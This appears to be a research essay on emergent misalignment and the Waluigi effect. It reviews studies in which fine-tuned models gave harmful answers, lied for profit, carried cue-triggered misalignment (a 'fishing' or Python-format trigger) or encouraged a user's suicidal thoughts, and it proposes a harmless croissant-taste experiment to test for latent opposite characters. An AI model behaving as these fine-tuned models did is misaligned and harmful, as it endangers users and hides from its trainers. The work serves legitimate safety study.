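A model can describe itself accurately without self-knowledge. If training has made the assistant a villain, it will probably answer "Which of these are you?" as a villain in a story would. An accurate answer is still good evidence of an organised character, because the same role governs both medical advice and self-description, but it is weak evidence that the model can observe its own tendencies.

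OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models described their own behaviour fairly well until researchers tried to correct it. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of the model on 800 wrong trivia answers or on insecure code, then on correct versions of the same data. Self-ratings and harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 across the 15 resulting models. In the trivia models, average harmfulness rose from near zero to 0.71 on a scale of 0 to 1, and corrective training reduced it to 0.43. Their self-rated misalignment fell further, from 0.62 to 0.14. The largest model recovered on both measures, with harmfulness falling from 0.80 to 0.18, but the smaller ones went back to describing themselves as harmless while still giving harmful answers.

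### Dark questionnaires

Another test is to train a model's self-description and see whether its behaviour follows. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on psychologists' questionnaires measuring Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, together called the Dark Triad. The smallest training set had 36 items, each paired with "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever scored higher for the trait. They also made "light" versions of each model from the same items with the answers reversed. In total, they produced 56 fine-tuned models from seven starting models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Llama.

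The changes carried over to a different questionnaire, where models trained on Machiavellianism scored 4.22 out of 5 on that trait, up from 2.73 before training. The dark models also endorsed harmful acts in moral dilemmas more often. The rate rose from 22% to 44% in dilemmas where every standard moral theory rejects the act, and from 50% to 72% in those where the harm would serve a greater good. They also lied more when given three chances to profit by lying at another player's expense, telling 1.44 lies on average, up from 1.03.

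Models trained on narcissism or psychopathy still scored highest on Machiavellianism, which suggests that the training produced a general bad character rather than the specific trait it targeted, though the untrained models also scored highest on Machiavellianism. The light models, which were trained toward good traits, are more relevant to the question of a latent opposite. Their average dark score was 1.89, compared with 2.73 for the untrained models, so training toward good traits did not bring out the opposite character on its own. Lulla and colleagues did not test whether a light model was easier to turn dark than an untrained one.

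It isn't clear how much of this is behaviour, because the dilemmas and the lying game also asked the models to choose an option in a short text, much like a questionnaire. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared 12 chat models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour on tasks that weren't about personality. To measure sycophancy, for example, they had a model judge a moral dilemma, then repeated the dilemma with a user's contrary opinion and checked whether the model changed its answer. Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, about what chance would give. Prompting a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had almost no effect on its sycophancy.

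Han and colleagues used prompts and Lulla and colleagues used fine-tuning, which may explain part of the difference. Larger models also did better in Han and colleagues' tests, and the largest Qwen model matched the human direction 82% of the time. Still, a questionnaire alone is a poor way to establish a character, and the mismatches in Weckauff and colleagues' models show that fine-tuning doesn't always fix this.

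### How little training removes it

A deeply rooted bad character should be hard to train away, but OpenAI's researchers easily reversed the misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had been fine-tuned on insecure code. After they fine-tuned it on secure code for 30 steps, or 120 examples, none of its answers were misaligned. Correct data on unrelated subjects could also reverse the misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* similarly reports that most kinds of corrective data left little misalignment in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, whatever had caused it.

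This is evidence against a counterpart that persists whatever the trainers do. But Nardo argued that training can't remove a bad character that hides from its trainers, and these models misbehaved openly. The speed of the realignment may also be partly an artefact. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment, but largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles.

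Harmful fine-tuning also continues to affect a model after realignment. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a few steps of harmful fine-tuning brought the full misalignment back in realigned models, and that models with longer initial training on the harmful data relapsed faster. The paper describes this as a general effect, in which a model adapts faster to any kind of data it has been trained on before. A relapse can therefore happen without a negative character that survived realignment.

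*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping the training early usually avoided it with little loss of skill at the task. A character that appears only after a model has mastered the task looks more like a side effect of continued training than something the model already had.

### Misalignment that returns on cue

Owain Evans directs the research group TruthfulAI and worked on both *Conditional misalignment* and the original insecure-code study. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that misalignment can return after inoculation when a prompt resembles the training data, and that the same often happens when developers mix the harmful data with good data.

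*Conditional misalignment* describes a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead. Evans described a similar model that suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry. GPT-4o fine-tuned on 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations gave misaligned answers 22% of the time when told to format its replies as Python code, and less than 0.4% of the time otherwise.

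The bad behaviour is lasting in one sense, because it returns in new conversations with users who ask for nothing harmful. It is also broader than the training data, which contained no advice about theft. But it depends on a cue from that data. Bigelow and colleagues' formula describes this well, since the bad character starts with low odds and a word such as "fishing" raises them sharply. Evans suspects that most sophisticated agency in current models works through personas and not through a hidden agent beneath them. A persona tied to seafood fits that view better than it fits a scheming counterpart, which would have no reason to limit itself to one topic.

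The attractor conjecture also predicts that the bad character should stay once it appears. These experiments used a fresh conversation for each question, so they don't test whether it would persist if, for example, a question about gardening followed the one about fishing.

### Drift in long conversations

Lu and colleagues ran long conversations in which one AI played the user for up to 15 turns. Each set of 100 conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like support or the nature of AI. They tracked each reply's position on their axis between the default assistant and other roles. The models stayed close to the assistant when helping with code or text, but drifted away when the simulated user was in distress or pressed them to reflect on their own awareness. All three models showed this pattern with all three simulated users. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a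 distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

Nardo's conjecture predicts a one-way drift, but Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, though only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. They infer that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. Their figures don't quite establish this, because the simulated user was replying to the model. A model stuck in a strange character would keep receiving strange messages, which would then predict its position well. An abrupt change of subject would separate the two explanations. Roose made such a change when he asked for help with a rake, and the chatbot's declarations of love later resumed.

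Lampinen and colleagues have evidence against the idea that a model moves into another character and can't return. They gave Gemma a written debate between two AIs, in which one insisted it was conscious and the other denied it. The model's representation of the relevant facts shifted back and forth with the argument, whereas an attractor should have held it on one side.

### Does any case show all three marks?

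| Case | Treats the character's claims as true | Describes itself accurately | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical role, by prompt or brief fine-tuning | Barely, in Llama 3.3 70B | Yes, it claims the role | Tested only with the role's prompt in place |
| Bad medical advice | Partly, in Llama 3.3 70B and two Qwen models | Yes, in Qwen 2.5 32B, and mostly in Llama 3.1 70B | Appears in new conversations without a prompt |
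| Insecure code | Partly, in Qwen 2.5 14B | No, in Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B | In GPT-4o, 120 examples removed it, but a cue can bring it back |
| Long conversation | Yes, on the topic discussed, in Gemma 3 27B | Not tested | Follows the user's messages |

Models trained on bad medical advice come closest to having a lasting bad character. They accept some of the villain's claims, usually admit to being harmful, and misbehave in new conversations. But these results come from different studies of different models, and no one has measured all three in the same model. The character also appears intermittently. Llama 3.3 70B gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time, and every one of Weckauff and colleagues' models looked worse over ten attempts than over one. So "a persistent tendency to play a bad character" describes such a model better than "a bad character".

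Even in this case, researchers had trained the model on harmful advice. Among the models trained toward good traits, Lulla and colleagues' light versions are the best candidates for a hidden counterpart, but the only result so far is that they score lower on the dark traits.

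## How to test for a latent negative character

Nobody has tested whether Lulla and colleagues' light models are easier to turn dark than models without that training. Harmless tastes suit such a test better than kindness, because if training a model to dislike croissants made a croissant lover easier to bring out, a villain learned in pretraining couldn't explain it. The experiment described here trains matched copies of one model on such tastes and compares how easily each copy takes on other characters. Published studies have already tried most of its parts separately.

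### Five copies of one model

Persona P could dislike croissants, love brass bands, prefer night trains to planes and write tersely, a combination that rarely appears in print. Its opposite would love croissants, hate brass bands, prefer planes to night trains and write verbosely. Persona Q could have four other tastes, including a dislike of beach holidays, which its opposite would love. The training examples can be short questions with short answers. In Tan and colleagues' data, for example, an assistant asked about music says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos.

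The untrained model's output should show no strong preference on any of these tastes. If it already favored croissants, a request for a croissant lover would only return the model to its earlier behavior. The experimenters can check this in advance and replace any taste that fails.

| Copy | Training answers | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | Gives the starting point |
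| Neutral | The same questions, answered without a preference | Shows what any fine-tuning on these topics does |
| P | The tastes of P | Tests for the opposite of P |
| Opposite of P | The reverse tastes | Shows whether the effect runs both ways |
| Q | The tastes of Q | Shows what training any persona does |

The neutral copy matters because harmless fine-tuning also changes how a model plays characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o rated items in character on a scale from 0 to 5. It gave the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Without the secure-code result, the whole increase from 19% to 73% could have been wrongly attributed to the insecure code.

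All the copies should come from one model, because models differ in how much any training changes them. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more after training on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60. This result is consistent with the Waluigi effect, but the paper notes that it may only reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

The copies also need to have learned their personas equally well. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic and measured the same behaviour on others. The two rates mostly followed a line,

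Φ⁻¹(rate on another topic) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. As an invented example, take α = −1 and β = 0.5. A copy that shows its persona in 84% of answers on the training topic would show it in 31% of answers elsewhere, and one that shows it in 50% would show it in 16%. The first copy would seem to have a more far-reaching persona when it had only learned the persona better. The experimenters should therefore save each copy at several points in training and compare versions with equal rates on the training topic. They should also update the same layers in every copy, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that training only the last three layers made unsafe behaviour spread less.

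Each copy then gets four kinds of prompt:

- neutral questions, such as how to spend a weekend in Lyon
- open requests for the opposite of P, such as "Answer as someone who loves croissants"
- open requests for the opposite of Q
- requests for a generic villain, such as a comic-book mastermind

Testers should word each request in several ways. *Conditional misalignment* reports that the rate of misaligned answers from one group of fine-tuned models ranged from 3% to 19% depending on the system prompt, with no clear pattern.

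Because P has four tastes, the experiment can also test Nardo's argument that one more bit is enough to reverse a whole persona. If a request mentions only croissants, a model that is just following it should start to love croissants and keep its other tastes. If the P copy also turns against brass bands and night trains, it has probably reversed the persona as a whole. The model could not have learned from earlier writing that these tastes belong together, so the link must have come from the training.

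### Three measures

The simplest measure is the share of a copy's replies to neutral questions that show the opposite character without any request for it. A judge, usually another language model, decides which replies do. Mukherjee and colleagues call this share the persona elicitation rate and exclude any test in which a quarter or more of the replies are garbled. If k of n replies show the character, they calculate the rate as (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). Without this adjustment, a rate of zero would have no finite value on a log-odds or normal scale.

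The second measure is elicitation cost. With N example answers in the prompt, Bigelow and colleagues' fitted formula for the character becomes

log-odds = b + γ · N^(1−α).

Here b is the model's starting inclination, γ is the weight it gives to examples, and α, which is not the α of the previous formula, makes each further example count for less. The character becomes more likely than not at N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)), and the predicted values of N* had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured ones. The method also works for harmless characters, which Bigelow and colleagues tested using an interest in music and an interest in science. The answer matching the character was "yes" for half of their questions and "no" for the other half, so a model that agreed with everything would not be mistaken for the character.

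The whole curve is more informative than N* alone, because different changes can lower N* by the same amount. In an invented case with b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the character takes over after 64 examples. Raising either b to −3 or γ to 0.67 lowers this to 36. A higher γ means that the model responds more strongly to examples, which assistant training can cause for many characters at once. A higher b for the croissant lover means that the character is more likely before the model sees any examples, which is closer to the Waluigi effect.

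Elicitation cost can also be measured without generating any replies. The experimenters write a few hundred sentences in the voice of the croissant lover and compute

log p(sentence | request, P copy) − log p(sentence | request, neutral copy).

If the average is 3, the P copy assigns these sentences about 20 times the probability that the neutral copy does. This test needs no judge, but it could miss a croissant-loving character that expresses itself in other words.

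The third measure reads each character from the activations, relative to the default. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses 150 sets of activations for each end of a trait. The experimenters can likewise collect 150 sets for the croissant lover, 150 for the croissant hater, and 150 from the untrained model answering blandly. They subtract the bland average from each character's average to get two separate directions, then run the same text through every copy and compare the readings.

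Even so, the two directions will probably share a component for having strong views on croissants, and training on P will strengthen it. A higher croissant-lover reading in the P copy is therefore weak evidence by itself. The evidence would be stronger if the training runs with the highest readings also needed the fewest examples to produce a croissant lover.

### Specificity in numbers

Specificity applies the subtraction in R, the earlier measure of reach, to any of the three measures:

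S = (change for the opposite of P) − (change for the opposite of Q),

where each change compares the P copy with the neutral copy instead of the untrained model. The following numbers are invented. They are the example lines needed before a copy is more likely than not to answer in character.

| Copy (invented numbers) | Opposite of P | Opposite of Q | Generic villain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40 | 50 | 60 |
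| Neutral | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| P | 8 | 20 | 24 |
| Q | 16 | 10 | 24 |

Line counts are easiest to compare as ratios, so the drops below are in halvings. For the P copy, the line count for the opposite of P fell from 32 to 8, which is log₂(32/8) = 2 halvings. The count for the opposite of Q fell from 40 to 20, which is 1 halving. Specificity is the difference, 2 − 1 = 1.

Bringing out the croissant lover took 40 lines in the untrained model and 8 in the P copy, but only a factor of 2 in that fivefold drop is specific to P. Any fine-tuning on these topics contributes a factor of 1.25, and training any persona contributes another 2, so comparing only these two models would overstate the effect. The villain was twice as easy to bring out in the P copy as in the neutral copy, but so was the beach lover, the opposite of Q, which means that training on P did not make the bad character especially easy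 to reach.

The Q copy serves as a check. In it, the opposite of Q fell by two doublings and the opposite of P by one, so the effect followed the persona. If the croissant lover had become easier to bring out in both copies, croissants would just be an easy topic. The copy trained on the opposite of P is another check, because its opposite is the croissant hater. A mirror effect should make the hater easier to bring out in that copy by about as much.

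Sturgeon and colleagues used a similar subtraction. They put biographical facts about a historical figure into a prompt and measured how strongly the model then favoured that figure's beliefs. Facts about the right person raised the score by 0.88, facts about other historical people by 0.67, and text from Wikipedia by 0.33. Subtracting 0.67 from 0.88 leaves only 0.21 that depended on the person, though the full effect would have looked impressive without the controls.

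### How many replies and how many training runs

If a copy gives no croissant-loving replies in 300 samples, its true rate could still be about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce none in 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With smaller samples, the true rate could be higher still. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) re-ran classic psychology experiments on language models with 120 to 160 scored replies per condition, and a result of zero still allowed a true rate of up to 3.1% with 120 replies or 2.3% with 160.

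Telling two low rates apart takes more. Take Drake and Eberstadt's 3.4% for low-rank training on insecure code and 1.1% for random directions. To distinguish two such rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

which gives about 650 replies. Distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300. Specificity needs still more, because it combines four measured rates and each adds its own noise. If the rate was 3.4% for the opposite of P in the P copy and 1.1% in the other three cases, the experimenters would need about 970 replies in each. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, does this kind of calculation for two rates. It also corrects for the number of comparisons, which matters here. Five copies make ten pairs, and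 four kinds of prompt make 40 comparisons, of which about two would pass a 5% test by chance alone. Naming specificity as the main result before the experiment starts avoids most of this problem.

These figures assume independent replies, but replies to the same question resemble one another. If the correlation between them is 0.05, 650 replies to eight questions carry about as much information as 130 independent ones, while ten replies to each of 65 questions would carry as much as about 450. Kaplan (2026) therefore treats the question as the unit of analysis in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, and found that adding questions improved precision more than using a better judge would.

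The questions also need to be chosen in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* notes that the well-known 20% misalignment rate for GPT-4o came from eight questions selected because they showed interesting behaviour, and that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions Betley and colleagues had preregistered.

More replies can't make up for too few training runs, because two copies trained on the same data from different random starting points, or seeds, can behave differently. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that three of the 12 open models showed significant misalignment with one seed but not with the other. Drake and Eberstadt found a gap of 0.05 between how far the insecure-code and secure-code models moved along the bad-persona direction, but it nearly disappeared when they averaged over four seeds.

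With s training runs and n replies from each, the standard error of a rate p is roughly √[σ²/s + p(1 − p)/(sn)], where σ is the standard deviation of the rate between runs. If p is 3% and σ is 2 percentage points, one run with 5,000 replies has a standard error of 2 points, nearly all of it from variation between runs. Five runs with 1,000 replies each reduce it to 0.9 points. Training each of the four fine-tuned copies five times and adding the untrained model makes 21 models. With 1,000 replies per model to each of the four kinds of prompt, the experiment needs 84,000 replies, far fewer than the million or more in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

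If the experimenters find no effect, they also need to check that their measures could have detected one. Kaplan compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then trains models on known doses of harmful advice to see which doses the measures detect. The experimenters could do the same with harmless doses by mixing croissant-loving answers into 1%, 5% and 25% of the neutral copy's training data. If the measures miss the 5% dose, finding nothing in the P copy is only weak evidence that it has no faint croissant-loving character.

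### Behaviour too rare to count

The opposite character may appear unprompted in fewer than one in a thousand replies. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains why plain sampling fails at such low rates. If the true rate is far below one in n, a sample of n replies will almost always contain no cases, so it can't distinguish that rate from a much lower one.

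Importance sampling solves this by drawing replies from a model that shows the behaviour often, then correcting for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, obtained that second model by steering the first. If p(x) is the original model's probability of writing reply x, q(x) is the steered model's, and h(x) is 1 when the reply shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k steered replies is

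(1/k) · Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ).

Suppose the P copy praises croissants once in 10,000 replies. A plain sample of 500 replies has a 5% chance of containing one that does. If a steered version praises them in 250 of 500 replies, and those 250 are on average 0.0002 times as likely under the original as under the steered version, the estimate is (250/500) × 0.0002, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues needed a tenth to a twentieth as many replies to match estimates from plain sampling, including for sycophancy and made-up facts in answers to harmless but leading questions.

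After the correction, this method estimates how often the unsteered copy would produce a character, whereas other steering experiments show only that a model can produce it. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and its estimate is unreliable if the steered version rarely writes the replies that the original would write. For example, the P copy might express a love of croissants through subtle hints while the steered version does so through gushing praise. The steered version's few subtle replies would then carry nearly all the weight in the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing some of the original model back into the steered one.

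They also found that harmless rewording of a question could change the probability of a bad reply by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for a single question means little. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the highest probabilities of a bad reply in a sample of questions to forecast the highest in a much larger set. For instance, if one question in 1,000 makes the P copy likely to praise croissants, a set of 1,000 new questions has a 63% chance of including at least one such question.

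For rates between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion, researchers can use multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a million might be split into six steps, each with a one in ten chance given the step before. Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply this to activations in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They score many sets of activations by how close each comes to producing a chosen word. They discard the low scorers, copy the rest, change the copies slightly and repeat with a higher threshold. Multiplying together the share that survives each round gives an estimate of the word's probability.

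So far this method covers only the chance of a single next word, such as "croissants", in models of one to four layers. The estimates also depend on a simplified description of normal activations, and a rival method tended to overestimate in tests. Training on P changes the activations, so a bias like this might differ between copies and look like specificity, though it would do little harm if it affected every copy equally. The experimenters should first test the method on each copy with behaviour common enough to count directly.

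### Wording, recognition, judges and steering

A persona's description can contain the result that it is supposed to predict. Bose measured whether models went along with a group's wrong answer, and described one persona as "comfortable disagreeing with others". A model given that description may resist the group because it is following an instruction, in which case its resistance is not evidence about its character. In another experiment, a model with an agreeable persona always granted a burdensome request and one with a disagreeable persona almost never did, whether or not the person asking had first done it a favour. The persona determined the response, which left no room for the favour to have an effect. The training data for P should therefore never contain a sentence such as "I dislike croissants". It should show the assistant choosing other things, and the test questions should come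 from a different setting, such as travel.

A model may also recognise a famous experiment and act out the expected result. When Bose re-ran Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group if the prompt presented it as a routine task. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, the model conformed 83% of the time with the textbook material and 39% of the time with invented material. Training data probably includes descriptions of the Waluigi effect too, so a model that recognised the set-up might turn into its opposite because that is the expected result. Using food tastes and never mentioning the effect makes recognition less likely. Adding prompts that name the effect would show how much recognition matters, and a made-up pastry could replace the croissant to rule out the influence of training data about croissant lovers.

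Reasoning can also hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before answering, on increasing shares of subtly harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%, although its activations had shifted steadily. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily too. If a model can reason, experimenters need to run every test with reasoning on and off.

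Judges make mistakes that matter most when the behaviour is rare. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction. If the judge flags a share p̂ of replies, catches a share q₁ of the real cases and correctly passes a share q₀ of the rest, the true rate is

(p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If 1% of replies actually praise croissants, a judge with q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.98 will flag 2.9% of replies. If 3% do, it will flag 4.6%. The difference between the two rates shrinks only slightly, from 2 points to 1.8, but the ratio falls from 3 to 1.6. Experimenters who compare copies with the same judge should therefore rely more on differences than on ratios, unless they correct the rates first.

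The correction requires many hand-labelled replies. In this example, estimating q₀ from 200 ordinary replies would give the corrected rate a standard error of about 1.1 points, as large as the rate itself. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrected estimates become unstable when the labelled set is small. Running the judge on a control copy takes less work, because the share of replies flagged there is the most the judge could have flagged wrongly. Drake and Eberstadt's judge flagged only 0.06% of the replies from one fully fine-tuned model, so it seldom mistook ordinary answers for misaligned ones. People can also read every flagged reply, because at these rates there are only a few dozen.

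A judge may also favour models from its own family. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes rescoring the same 200 pairs of replies with judges from Alibaba, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two hundred pairs can show whether an effect has the same direction across judges, but not its exact size.

Finally, prompting and steering can give opposite results. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used each method to give models 25 personality profiles and measured how often the models answered harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, a highly conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest when prompted, with 3.8% unsafe answers. When steered, it gave 81.8% unsafe answers, the highest rate of any persona, even after Li and colleagues matched how strongly the two methods brought out the persona in harmless conversation.

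A virtuous persona produced the worst behaviour, which may look like a Waluigi effect, but Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation that does not involve an opposite character. In this model, the direction for conscientiousness points away from the direction for refusing requests, so steering toward one weakens the other. The answers were orderly and helpful, not careless or hostile. In Gemma 3 27B, unsafe answers under steering stayed near 10% whatever the persona. In the croissant experiment, the main result should come from prompting, because the Waluigi effect usually concerns what prompts can bring out. An effect that appears only under steering would need a separate explanation.

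### Separating the three views

The four kinds of prompt distinguish the Waluigi effect from the other two views better than they distinguish those two from each other. Training on croissants should leave specificity near zero whether a bad character existed before the persona or is only role-play. To tell these two views apart, the experimenters can then fine-tune every copy on wrong trivia answers, which made GPT-4.1 models broadly harmful in Vaugrante and colleagues' study. If a general bad character already existed, it should appear under neutral prompts in every copy, without changing any copy's opinion of croissants. If the P copy instead began to praise croissants while the Q copy began to praise beaches, each would be turning into its own opposite. The strict role-play view predicts that no character will appear without a request, though its defenders could reply that the wrong answers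 served as the request.

The table applies only if the results hold across training seeds and several pairs of personas, because a single pair might differ for reasons unrelated to opposites.

| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| The opposite of P becomes easier to bring out in the P copy than the opposite of Q does, and the reverse holds in the Q copy | A persona brings its opposite within reach |
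| A request that mentions only croissants also reverses the P copy's other tastes | The persona's opposite exists as a unit |
| The P copy praises croissants under neutral prompts more often than the neutral copy does, and keeps doing so in new conversations | An opposite character that shows itself unasked |
| After training on wrong trivia, each copy reverses its own tastes | A persona brings its opposite with it |
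| After training on wrong trivia, all copies become unpleasant but keep their tastes | A general bad character that was there before the persona |
| The opposite appears only on request, reverses only the tastes mentioned, and costs the same in the P copy as in the neutral copy | Role-play on request |
| The opposite of P becomes harder to bring out in the P copy | Evidence against the Waluigi effect, but open between the other two views |
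| Every character, including the villain, becomes easier by the same factor | Open between the other two views, since training has only made the model more flexible |
| The croissant lover becomes easier in the P copy, but the croissant hater does not become easier in the copy trained on the opposite of P | Open, since the model may be returning to an earlier liking for croissants |
| The readout rises but the rate and the elicitation cost do not change | Open, since the readout may reflect strong views on croissants in general |
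| The effect appears only under steering, or only when the prompt names the experiment | Open, since the method or recognition may have caused it |
| Nothing changes, and the measures also miss the 5% dose | Open, since the test was too weak |
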